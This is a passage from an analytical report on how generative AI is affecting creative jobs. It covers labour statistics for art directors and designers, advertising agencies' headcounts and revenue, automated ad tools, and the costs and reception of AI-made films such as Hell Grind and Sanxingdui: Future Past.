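| Special effects artists and animators | +1.6% | −0.3% |
| Graphic designers | +2.1% | −1.7% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | – | −2.9% |
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |

The Bureau expects jobs in directing creative work to grow slightly faster than average and jobs in producing it to stagnate or shrink. For art directors at least, this contradicts the forecast that AI will reduce the number of middlemen. It agrees with the simple task model, in which cheaper production makes direction a larger part of each project.

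These projected changes are all small. A 1.7% fall would mean only a few thousand fewer graphic designer jobs after a decade, out of about 266,000 in 2024. The Bureau is unlikely to project large changes because it assumes that technology will change work at its historical pace. It says its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change".

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff research new technologies but adjust the figures conservatively, when they find convincing evidence. According to the bureau's slides, staff used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, not to set the projections. In the 2024–34 edition, the bureau lists no special adjustment for art directors. It lists one for actors, made partly because of AI, although actors have one of the lowest exposure scores in the arts.

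The small decline projected for animators follows a larger one that has already happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* puts their number at 57,100 in 2024 and 51,900 in 2025. That is a 9% drop in one year, yet the projected loss over the next ten years is just 100 jobs. Revisions can affect comparisons between editions, but a nearly flat forecast after such a steep fall deserves some suspicion.

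Forecasters disagree even on the current number of art directors. Arizona State University's *Art Directors* starts from about 100,000 in 2025, about 40,000 fewer than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure, and predicts 13% growth by 2035. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) recommends paying attention to the direction and relative size of changes, not the exact values. But forecasts for graphic designers differ even in direction, with Arizona State University's *Graphic Designers* predicting 5.9% growth and the Bureau predicting a decline.

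### Forecasts from employers, unions and authors' societies

The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey covered 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 countries. Graphic design ranked 11th among the jobs these employers expected to decline fastest over the next five years, according to Creative Boom's *It's official*. The Forum's previous report had described the occupation as "moderately growing".

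Part of the decline may be a change of job title. Nossi College's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* notes that the same survey put UI/UX designers, who plan how apps and websites look and work, among the fastest-growing roles. Nossi teaches design, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but a similar shift happened at newspapers as web design grew elsewhere. The survey covers only employers, who may know little about whether small clients, such as café owners, plan to stop hiring freelancers.

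The Animation Guild, a Hollywood union, and three other artists' groups commissioned a much gloomier forecast from the consultancy CVL Economics. *Future Unscripted* (2024) surveyed 300 executives and managers in the entertainment industry in late 2023. Three-quarters of them said AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. CVL estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years, including 118,500 in film, television and animation, or about 21% of the jobs in those industries.

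"Disrupt" is used loosely here, since it covers both jobs that disappear and jobs that an employer combines with others. Three-quarters is also a surprisingly high share for late 2023, when video generators could make only a few seconds of unreliable footage. Some executives may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters, directors and other authors, predicts income instead of jobs. CISAC commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published it in December 2024. It puts 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a total loss of €22 billion over five years. CISAC campaigns for AI companies to pay for the works they train on, and a large predicted loss helps its case, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the figures. They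 depend on assumptions about how readily AI works will replace human ones. In the book and image markets, how readily this happened varied a great deal by category.

UNESCO's 2026 report on cultural policy, *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, gives the same 24% and 21% for the same year. The match suggests that UNESCO took its figures from the CISAC study, so the two sets of figures are probably a single forecast.

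### The number of art directors since 2016

The Bureau's forecasts of art directors' jobs go back far enough to show how accurate they are. The figures for 2016, 2018 and 2022 come from CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook*, an archived edition of the Bureau's *Art Directors*, and CareerExplorer.

| Year | Art directors in the US | Forecast growth over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 90,300 | +7% |
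| 2018 | 101,000 | +1% |
| 2022 | 135,100 | +6% |
| 2024 | 135,000 | +4% |
| 2025 | 140,200 | +4% |

In 2016 the Bureau expected about 97,000 art directors by 2026. There were already 140,200 in 2025, a rise of 55% since 2016 instead of the projected 7%. In 2018 it forecast an increase of only 900 over ten years, which was even less accurate. Changes in definitions and methods may account for some of the difference, but the Bureau clearly underestimated growth in this occupation even before generative AI made forecasting harder.

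Most of the growth came before image generators were widely available. The number then stayed level between 2022 and 2024 and rose by about 4% in 2025. If AI were quickly eliminating art director jobs, the number should have started to fall.

About 62% of art directors were self-employed in 2024, so total employment is much larger than the number on company payrolls. Salary by Occupation gives the official payroll count as 50,370 in May 2024, and Adobe gives 53,070 for May 2025. That is an increase of about 5%, compared with 0.8% for all jobs over the same year. But these payroll estimates pool three years of surveys, so they are slow to show sudden changes.

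Pay for art directors can fall even as their number grows. Their median salary was $114,850 in May 2025, which Adobe calculates was 5.8% lower than in 2015 after inflation. Over the same period, graphic designers' real pay fell 1.2%, while animators' rose 17.4%. Much of this change came before generative AI, and the figures exclude the self-employed. So far, they offer little support for the prediction that people will pay more for taste than for craft.

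Official statistics put producers in the same category as directors, so they can't show whether AI is reducing the need for producers in particular.

### Earnings and jobs since ChatGPT

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, tested whether exposure scores predict actual losses. He compared more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024, using payroll data and a Census Bureau survey that includes the self-employed.

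Earnings did not fall in the more exposed occupations. The payroll data show a slight rise that could easily be chance, and the Census data show a modest increase in 2023 that partly faded in 2024. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, but this result depends on the details of the analysis. Makridis described the findings as only "somewhat positive" because of statistical uncertainty (W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*).

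Working hours changed more clearly. Artists in exposed occupations worked longer from 2022, and if their earnings hardly changed, their hourly pay may have fallen. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't have caused an increase that began earlier that year.

The comparison between occupations has two other weaknesses. Actors count as less exposed, and many of them lost work because of the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which could make the exposed occupations look better than they were. The comparison would also show no effect if AI reduced demand for all artists equally.

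Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reaches a firmer conclusion about California, arguing that AI is not responsible for the state's loss of creative-industry jobs. The number of these jobs fell by about 114,000 between late 2022 and 2025, from 848,000 to 734,000. Film, television and sound lost nearly 30% of their jobs. The report's main evidence is that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of the economy.

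That evidence is less direct than it sounds because the occupation data are national, according to the methods section, although the text describes these occupations as Californian. The data also include software developers, whose numbers could raise the average while illustrators lose work.

Otis College also divided the losses into national, industry and local causes. Suppose an industry loses 10% of its jobs across the country and 20% in California, while total employment stays level. The method attributes half of California's loss to the industry and half to the state. By this method, California lost 57,000 more jobs than expected from the national figures, and high living costs are a plausible reason. But if AI caused part of an industry's national decline, the method would count that part as an industry trend, so it can't rule out AI as a cause of those losses.

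Politano (2026) takes AI more seriously as a cause in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*. America lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and sound lost over 100,000, nearly a third of the sector, and written publishing lost over 70,000, while in-person entertainment kept growing. Politano thinks this contrast may be the clearest evidence of AI's influence, but stresses that the cause of any particular loss is hard to prove.

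Figures on AI use fit Politano's pattern. A Census Bureau survey cited by Otis College found that 46% of publishing businesses, 43% of film and sound businesses and 41% of broadcasters used AI, compared with around 20% in the performing arts and sports. The industries that lost the most jobs were therefore heavy users. But they are also the industries most affected by social media and the streaming slump, so they could have lost more jobs than live performance even without AI.

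The loss in film and sound is close to the Animation Guild's estimate of 118,500 and happened within roughly the same period, but this doesn't show that the forecast was correct. CVL predicted how many jobs AI would disrupt in a broader sector of about 550,000 jobs, while Politano counted all net losses, whatever their cause.

### Why the figures disagree

| | Makridis | Otis College | Politano |
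|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Artists by occupation, across the US | Jobs in California's creative industries, with a separate national count by occupation | Jobs in US creative industries |
| Period | 2017–2024 | Late 2022 to 2025 for the main losses | Four years to September 2026 |
| Self-employed | In the Census data | Missing from the industry count | Probably missing |
| Main result | No clear fall in earnings; mixed employment results | Industries shrank while exposed occupations grew | Digital media shrank while in-person arts grew |

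Job counts by industry and by occupation can give opposite results and both be correct. When a film studio closes, the industry count includes the lost jobs of accountants, carpenters and drivers as well as artists. Many artists work in other industries. Only 3% of art directors had payroll jobs in film and video in 2024, so if a third of those jobs disappeared, the total number of art directors would fall by 1%.

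Self-employment widens the gap, and 63% of animators work for themselves. An animator who loses her studio job and starts freelancing leaves the industry's payroll but is still counted as an animator. She may have half as much work as before and still count as employed. A stable number of art directors is therefore less reassuring than it looks, though self-employment can't explain the rise in payroll jobs.

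The results also depend on the dates chosen. Makridis's data end in 2024, before the release of Sora 2 and other recent video models. The industry figures start near the peak of a boom, after streaming companies had spent heavily on new programmes. The companies then cut their budgets when subscriptions failed to cover the cost. California gained 68,000 creative jobs between 2020 and late 2022, about 60% of the number it lost afterwards. Much of the later loss may therefore reflect the end of unusual hiring.

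The 2023 strikes stopped much of Hollywood's production for months, but they can't explain why job losses continued into 2026. Studio consolidation and the movement of production abroad are more plausible causes of the later losses. Both reduce American jobs even if no one uses AI. AI can add to those losses, since a studio under pressure to save money has more reason to try it as a cheaper way of making effects.

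Using AI doesn't always save money. The owner of a visual effects company told Otis College about a well-known television production where 15 artists were correcting AI footage, which cancelled out the expected savings. An industry can adopt AI widely, lose jobs for other reasons and still need people to correct AI output.

Data from the wider economy suggest that exposure to AI is starting to reduce employment slightly. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025. Losses were largest among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople, so this is weak evidence about artists.

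### Entry-level jobs

Total employment can remain stable while hiring of young workers falls. In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist them.

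Another study from the same year, by the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that American companies that adopted AI cut junior employment relative to other companies, mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Critics of this kind of research point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies, which employ many workers exposed to AI, had overhired during the pandemic. Both studies are designed to account for shocks to particular companies, but neither focuses on creative work.

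The evidence on creative jobs is mostly anecdotal. A video editor told Otis College that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor and that management had suggested AI tools instead. Several others worried about how newcomers would learn. Otis College concludes that entry-level jobs are not yet disappearing on a large scale. Vu and Laghaei warn that good-enough AI work may leave junior designers fewer small jobs to train on.

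A decline in junior design jobs would affect art directors only after several years. Most art directors have at least five years' experience in another job, often as graphic designers, illustrators or photographers, and the Bureau now expects the number of graphic designers and illustrators to fall. An agency that stops hiring junior designers in 2026 saves their salaries immediately but may not notice a shortage of people to promote until 2031 or later. By then, AI may have changed how many art directors it wants.

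## Art directors, agencies and agents: surveys, interviews and company records

The number of American art directors has risen slightly since image generators arrived, but a job count can't show which parts of the job they still do. An art director interprets the client's brief, sets the look, chooses and briefs the people who make the work, reviews what they send, and defends the result to the client. AI, the client or the illustrator could take over some of these tasks and leave the rest to the art director.

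### The job, task by task

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. Adobe asked nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan how much they use AI for six common tasks. Adobe sells Photoshop and several AI tools, so it benefits if creative people seem comfortable with AI. The table pairs some of the survey's tasks with the most similar parts of an art director's job.

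| Part of the job | Nearest task in the survey | Use AI at all | AI performs the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the brief | Researching references and styles | 86% | 13% |
| Setting the look | Brainstorming | 83% | 10% |
| Choosing and briefing makers | None | – | – |
| Reviewing and defending the work | Reviewing with collaborators or clients | 56% | 8% |

Most respondents get some help from AI with each of these tasks, but few hand a whole task over to it. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) puts AI use in reviews much lower, at 24% of American professionals, perhaps because it counts only substantial use.

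People still do most of the work of defining the brief. Deneumostier Arce (2024), in *The Creative Process in the age of AI*, interviewed ten art directors in Amsterdam, one of whom said AI couldn't work out what a client wanted because that takes clarification and thought. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then and can ask clarifying questions, so this evidence is dated. Some clients now do a little of this work themselves by sending an AI-generated picture as the brief.

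In setting the look, AI mainly replaces the hours an art director used to spend making an idea visible. One of the Amsterdam art directors wanted to show the cosmetics brand Rituals an image of a phone booth on Dam Square in winter. Such a photograph was hard to find or to build in Photoshop, but AI made a version good enough to present. The art director still came up with the idea. A creative director told Adobe that their team gives its brief to AI as well, and starts again if AI comes up with any of the team's ideas.

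Choosing and briefing makers is the task most likely to disappear, because art directors who make the picture themselves don't need to brief anyone. Another of Deneumostier Arce's interviewees, who has no training in graphic design, now makes storyboards with AI. There is much less evidence that illustrators are taking over art direction. Some illustrators have always worked directly for clients, and none of these studies examined whether more of them do so now.

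AI is weaker at reviewing work. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects passed almost three times as many as human evaluators did. Online advertising is an exception, because software can choose between pictures by counting clicks.

Defending the work to a client now includes explaining how the team made it. One art director told Adobe that her team may use AI people in mock-ups but not in finished ads. Another works under a policy that allows AI in final work only if the developer trained the model ethically and the result doesn't infringe copyright. Somebody has to know where every picture came from and vouch for it to the client. On smaller jobs, there may be no work to defend. Several of Adobe's respondents make fewer social media posts than they used to because some clients now generate their own.

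### What art directors and other creatives report

The ten art directors in Amsterdam mostly didn't feel that AI threatened their own jobs. They worried about people in music, writing and production. The freelancers Hasan interviewed in Bangladesh also tended to think the losses would fall on someone else. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing a job they don't know well. Only two of the ten art directors had extensive experience with AI. One said that some agencies had fired many people within months of Midjourney's launch, but this is second-hand, and interviews with ten people in one city can't show how common such firings were.

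Adobe surveyed 1,433 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026 for *How AI Is redistributing creative work*. Of these, 606 were creative professionals and the rest were creators, a group that includes hobbyists. Over 85% of the professionals felt positive about AI, yet 46% of those in the United States and 51% of those in Britain were likely to call it a threat to their profession. These answers are compatible, since a retoucher may like finishing work faster and still worry about having less paid work.

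Adobe also reports that job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. This is poor evidence of rising demand. The first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source alone could easily produce an 8% difference. The same problem affects the rise in the share of postings that list AI skills, from 10% to 15%, though that change is proportionally larger and fits what the professionals said.

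Participants in Britain's CREAATIF project were much more pessimistic. For *Creative Industries and GenAI*, Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025) collected 283 survey responses between June and October 2024 and held workshops with 52 freelancers. Of the respondents, 68% said generative AI had reduced their job security, while 31% said it had improved their productivity. One workshop participant said it was harder to negotiate rates because AI work was available at a fraction of the price.

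Three-quarters of the survey respondents belonged to a union and 77% were freelance, partly because unions distributed the first round of the survey. People who fear for their work may also have been more likely to respond. No respondent in advertising or visual arts reported better job security, but only nine worked in advertising and 31 in visual arts and design. In the performing arts, 82% reported less security, although actors and dancers have some of the lowest exposure scores in the arts. The scores may not account for threats such as voice cloning, or respondents may have reported their fears as well as their experience.

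Both kinds of survey rely on what respondents know. An illustrator knows that a magazine has stopped hiring them, but not whether it uses AI, found someone cheaper or cut its budget. An agency may never hear about the café that made its own menu. Surveys of working creatives also leave out anyone who has left the trade, which makes it look healthier than it is. Company accounts avoid some of these problems because they record what clients paid and how many people the company employed.

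### WPP, Omnicom and Publicis

WPP, a British group that owns advertising, media-buying and public relations agencies, had about 111,000 employees in June 2024 (Morningstar's *WPP posts 70% half-year profit slump, halves dividend amid job cuts*), 104,083 in June 2025 and 97,388 in June 2026 (WPP's *2026 Interim Results*, 2026). Its headcount fell 12% in those two years, during which image and video generators improved greatly.

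Causes other than AI seem to explain most of the fall in WPP's income. Agencies measure their income as revenue less pass-through costs, which is what they keep after paying outside suppliers on a client's behalf. WPP's fell 5.4% in 2025, after adjusting for exchange rates and for companies it bought or sold. In WPP's *Strategy Update and 2025 Preliminary Results* (2026), its chief executive, Cindy Rose, blames excessive complexity, lack of an integrated way of working and inconsistent execution. WPP sells AI services, so she has little reason to blame AI. But the accounts also attribute part of the decline to lost clients. In 2025 Mars moved its worldwide media buying, and Coca-Cola its North American media buying, from WPP to its French rival Publicis.

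Publicis has kept growing, with revenue up 5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026). WPP estimates that the market for agency services is growing by about 5% a year. If so, WPP's share of that market fell by about a tenth in 2025.

Publicis's growth doesn't show that creative agencies are safe. About 62% of its revenue comes from "connected media", its term for media buying, commerce, customer data and influencer marketing, and this part grew by a high single-digit percentage. If it grew by 8%, the remaining 38%, which includes creative work and technology consulting, barely grew.

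WPP's half-year figures allow a rough estimate of how many job losses AI could explain. Its average headcount fell by 8,468, or 8.0%, between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while like-for-like revenue less pass-through costs fell 4.7%. If headcount had fallen only as fast as revenue, about 5,000 jobs would have gone. The other 3,500 or so reflect whatever let WPP earn the same revenue with fewer people, including the merging of support departments and perhaps AI. AI could explain more than 3,500 of the losses, since it may also have reduced revenue if clients made their own ads or demanded lower prices because they knew the agency's costs had fallen.

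The results by division don't follow the usual story either:

| Division of WPP | Share of revenue less pass-through costs | Like-for-like change, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Media | 46% | −5.4% |
| Creative | 49% | −4.9% |
| Production | 5% | +1.6% |

Production was WPP's only division to grow, although one would expect AI to affect it first. The division is small, and WPP attributes its growth to new clients and strong business in Asia and Latin America. Revenue can also grow while software does more of the work. WPP attributes the fall in media revenue to clients it lost the year before, and the fall in creative revenue to lower client spending. Within the creative division, the brand and design agencies continued to grow.

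WPP's revenue decline is also slowing. Third-quarter revenue was down 2.1% like for like, according to Sostav.ru's *WPP заявила о стабилизации бизнеса на фоне сокращения падения выручки* (2026). Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026) mentions renewed partnerships with Coca-Cola and DoorDash. If AI were steadily making agencies unnecessary, revenue should have fallen faster as the tools improved. However, the recent figures look better than they should because they are compared with a bad previous year.

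Omnicom's figures are almost useless for judging AI's effects because the American group bought its rival Interpublic in November 2025. Together, the two companies had 128,200 employees at the end of 2024 and 120,000 a year later, a fall of 6.4% that Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025* (2026) attributes to a probable mix of redundancies, ordinary departures and the sale of agencies. Omnicom's 2025 revenue of $17.3 billion (Omnicom (2026)) includes only about five weeks of Interpublic's business, so it isn't comparable with the previous year's.

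Axios' *Omnicom to lay off 4,000 after IPG deal* (2025) reports that Omnicom planned about 4,000 layoffs and that the sale of businesses would affect another 10,000 people. Many of those 10,000 probably kept their jobs under a new owner. By February 2026, the company had sold or left businesses with over $800 million in annual revenue, according to Omnicom's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Two merging companies need only one finance department whether or not they use AI, but AI may have made a merger more attractive to companies that expected their older services to lose value.

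### Clients who don't hire an agency

Large companies were taking advertising work in-house long before image generators. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that 42% of its members had an in-house agency in 2008, 78% in 2018 and 82% in 2023. Generative AI therefore can't explain most of the growth. An art director who leaves an agency for a bank's design team is still an art director, so agencies can lose business while the number of art directors rises.

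AI seems to have made in-house work cheaper for some companies. The payments company Klarna said in May 2024 that AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing, including $6 million from cheaper images, and that it had cut spending on outside marketing suppliers by a quarter. Klarna was promoting itself as a pioneer of AI before selling shares to the public, so these figures are probably somewhat overstated.

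Meta and Google go further, offering advertising with no art director at either company. An advertiser supplies a web address, a goal such as ticket sales, and a budget. The software writes headlines, generates or alters pictures, and combines them into many versions. It then selects who sees each version and shifts the budget towards those that perform best. Google introduced Performance Max, its tool for automated campaigns, in 2021 and later added generated text and images. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described a future in which a business would only have to state its goal and connect a bank account.

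Meta said in January 2025 that more than four million advertisers used at least one of its generative tools. That figure includes businesses that only used a tool to extend the background of a photograph, and many small advertisers never had an agency to replace. WPP has responded with its own self-service product, WPP Open Pro. If clients adopt it, WPP would remain an intermediary but need fewer people for each campaign.

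These tools replace the art director's choice between sketches with a measurement, which works only if enough people see the ad. Suppose one picture gets clicks from 1.0% of viewers and another from 1.2%. A standard rule of thumb for the number of views each picture needs is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average click rate and d is the difference to detect. With p at 0.011 and d at 0.002, n is about 43,500. Testing twenty pictures would take about 870,000 views, which would cost $8,700 at $10 per thousand.

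A national retailer can easily buy that many views. A café with $500 gets 50,000, or 2,500 for each of its twenty pictures, so any differences it measured between them would mostly be due to luck. The platforms need fewer views because they drop the worst pictures early and can learn from other advertisers' results. But clicks don't help anyone choose a poster for a station wall, and they are a poor guide to whether a brand will still seem distinctive in five years. Art directors should therefore be safest where results are slow or hard to measure.

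### Whether good judgement becomes scarcer

Directing may become more valuable when anyone can generate images, a serious alternative to the forecast that AI will reduce the number of art directors. Simple arithmetic supports the case for directing better than the usual appeals to taste. If the quality of candidate images follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of sixty is about 2.3 standard deviations better. Picking at random gives a typical image on average in either case, so a perfect judge adds nearly three times as much value with sixty candidates as with three.

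AI pictures tend to resemble one another, which reduces the gain. But if they varied half as much as an illustrator's sketches, the best of sixty would still be about 1.2 of the original standard deviations above average. The cost of a poor choice hasn't fallen. If the railway spends £200,000 on poster sites, a picture that works 5% better is worth about £10,000 of extra advertising, even if it cost nothing to make.

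Art directors make mistakes, and reviewing sixty pictures takes longer than reviewing three. A more basic difficulty is that useful skills aren't necessarily scarce. A marketing manager may believe she can choose well enough herself, and for a routine poster she may be right. Adobe estimates that about twelve million Americans are training for creative work, 93% of them switching from other kinds of job. The estimate comes from an online survey, Adobe has an interest in selling these people software, and most of them may never finish training. Even a small fraction of them would be a large addition to an occupation of about 140,000 people.

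If good judgement were getting scarcer, art directors' pay should rise faster than designers', and employers should pay more for a proven record. But in official figures, art directors' real pay fell further than designers' between 2015 and 2025. A better test would track the pay gap from 2022 onwards. The Upwork evidence that clients now care less about skill comes mainly from translation and writing, so it may not apply to art directors.

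Hiring fits the argument better, because payroll jobs for art directors have grown faster than jobs in general. Adobe's postings add almost no evidence on this, because art directors account for 5% of those that require AI skills, or roughly 85 advertisements, and Adobe gives no earlier figure for comparison. More jobs at lower real pay would suggest that the supply of art directors has grown at least as fast as demand. The growth in jobs is good news for people who want to become art directors, but it doesn't mean that employers will pay more for taste.

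### Agents, picture libraries and commissioning editors

There is less evidence about other intermediaries. American statistics put literary agents in the same occupation as sports agents and performers' managers, so they can't show whether AI is reducing the number of literary agents. Agents now have AI training licenses to negotiate. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for permission to train an AI model on their work for three years. An agent's usual 15% of that is $375, so an agency would need such deals for a great many books to support itself on them.

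Illustration agents take a share of each commission, so they lose income when their artists lose work. In a survey of about 800 people by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. These figures are self-reported too, and people who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. An agent with a few famous illustrators could still do well because clients want those particular artists, but one who supplies competent, anonymous pictures for textbooks is more at risk.

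Picture libraries can earn money from the technology that competes with their photographers, though they pay contributors part of what they earn. Shutterstock made $104 million in 2023 by licensing images and other material to companies that train AI, and Getty Images launched its own image generator the same year. Record labels that licensed their catalogues to Suno are in a similar position.

Generative AI has given commissioning editors more to read. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after receiving more than 500 machine-written submissions in less than three weeks. Its editor still had to find the good stories, and the extra submissions made that more laborious. Editors can also keep their jobs but buy different work. A translator told Katell and colleagues that clients no longer commissioned translations, only reviews of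 AI-generated text.

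## Film and television: small teams, budgets and audiences

A feature film needs far more people than a poster does, and its budget lists what each group costs. The hypothetical budget below, in millions of dollars, is for an action film with many visual effects. The middle column is for a version in which real actors perform in settings made with AI, and the last column is for one in which AI generates every image and voice.

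| | Conventional | Real actors, AI settings | Everything generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Director and producers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cast | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Crew and shoot | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Sets, costumes and locations | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Visual effects, or generating the shots | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Editing, sound and music | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurance, legal and other costs | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
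| **Production budget** | **50** | **30** | **12** |
| Marketing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **75** | **55** | **37** |

AI saves the most money on physical production, because nobody has to build sets, light them or feed a crew. It saves little on writing, which was already cheap. A producer who also generated the script would save another 3% of the original budget but risk wasting the money spent on the rest of the film.

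Somebody still has to decide what each shot should look like. Yang, a Chinese film-maker who uses AI, told China Daily (2026) that her team strictly controls lighting, camera movement and composition in every frame. Editors may have more work, since they have many more clips to choose from.

Marketing costs the same however the producer makes the film, so in this example generating everything cuts the production budget by 76% but the total cost by only 51%.

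### *Hell Grind*: 15 people and two weeks

*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld, cost far less than even the last column suggests. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI video models, made it to demonstrate its platform. The company's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that 15 people, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, made the film in around two weeks for under $500,000, and that a comparable conventional film could cost around $50 million. Computing accounted for $400,000 of the film's cost, according to the company's press release, reprinted in The Philippine Herald as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*.

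The two weeks cover only the execution and exclude the several years the film-makers had worked on the idea and script. The budget leaves less than $100,000 for everything except computing. Divided among 15 people, that is under $6,700 each, even if the music and script cost nothing. Much of the hundredfold saving therefore comes from paying people very little or leaving some of their pay out of the budget.

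Higgsfield may not have spent $400,000 on computing either. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects what the clips cost, or would have cost, on Higgsfield's own platform.

The team threw away nearly everything it generated. It made 16,181 clips to get the 253 final shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine and said that some scenes with several characters needed hundreds of attempts. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, and the prompts were often around 3,000 words long, with instructions such as "no floating props" (Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*).

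If the other 70 minutes needed as many attempts, the team generated about 61,500 clips, or 256 hours of video. That is just under 300 clips per person per day, which take a little over an hour to watch, so two weeks is plausible. The computing would have cost about $26 per minute of video generated. The cheaper of the two models that Artificial Analysis rated equally costs $2.55 a minute, so generating the same 256 hours with it would cost about $39,000. A team could make a similar film for a small fraction of *Hell Grind*'s budget if the cheaper model handled long scenes equally well.

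By late May only a first episode of about 22 minutes was available. Notebookcheck described the response as largely negative, although viewers acknowledged the technical progress. Barlow attended the London premiere in June and concluded in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks* (2026) that Hollywood could stop panicking for now. Higgsfield had also shown the film at a separate event near the Cannes Film Festival, which some headlines misreported as a premiere at the festival itself.

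Ticket sales matter less to Higgsfield than to most producers, because its film *Hell Grind* advertises the company's software. Patton (2026) reported in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* that Higgsfield began sharing the film's prompts in August through a free online academy.

### Films by one person

Mikhail Kumarov, one of *Hell Grind*'s directors, told Higgsfield's behind-the-scenes crew that "the future is one person making a whole film". So far, people working alone with AI have mainly made shorts. Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs*, based on an idea he had been unable to film for ten years, in 242 hours, or about six working weeks, using 3,229 AI generations (Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*).

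Liu Ziyu, a former train driver from Yunnan in south-western China, made the short *Zombie Scavenger* alone in ten days for 3,000 yuan, or about $440, according to City News Service's *Viral Chinese AI Animated Short Wins Hollywood Acclaim*. The South China Morning Post reported that people watched it more than 60 million times and that the AI film-maker PJ Accetturo publicly offered to hire Liu. But viewers watched for free, and the most concrete reward in these accounts was the job offer.

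### *Sanxingdui* and the film about a calf

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the Chinese feature that opened in October 2026, had a larger team than *Hell Grind* and took much longer. Bona, the producer, says nearly 100 people worked on it for over two years and that it cost more than ten million yuan, or $1.5 million (Lang, 2026, *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*). *Caijing* had reported a team of a few dozen.

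If 100 people had worked full-time for two years, the budget would have come to only 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) per person per year, even with nothing spent on computing. Probably either many of them worked on the film for only part of that time, or the budget leaves out some wages.

Cinemas held more than 10,000 screenings of the film on its opening day. It took 1.21 million yuan in its first four days, which at 29 yuan a ticket is about 42,000 viewers. Even if all of them had come on the first day, the average audience would have been about four people per screening. A reporter from the news agency AFP found four people at one screening, according to *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026).

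The film's ticket sales fell by 60% or more on the second weekend, and the most optimistic forecast for its full run was about 3.07 million yuan (Lang (2026), in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*). Chinese producers and distributors usually keep about 40% of ticket sales, so even that total would bring them only about 1.2 million yuan, against a budget of over ten million.

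Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, thinks the public accepts AI in short films but is highly sceptical of it in major features (Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*). He may be right, but plenty of films with real actors also flop, and one film's failure isn't enough to tell whether audiences disliked AI or *Sanxingdui* itself. Bona has another AI science-fiction feature in production, though its producers say they will keep making live-action films too (由 (2026), in *China's first AI-made feature film seeks to offer audiences something original*).

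Two months earlier, *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated film about a newborn calf, had become a hit with Chinese audiences. Its director, Xin Yumeng, a former interior designer, said he spent five years making it with second-hand equipment and no AI (Dao Insights' *Niu Lai*). His mother, Sun Lifang, wrote the script and voiced some of the characters. The Associated Press could not verify that only two people made the film, according to AsiaOne's *A Chinese animated film mocked as 'terrible' becomes a box-office hit* (2026).

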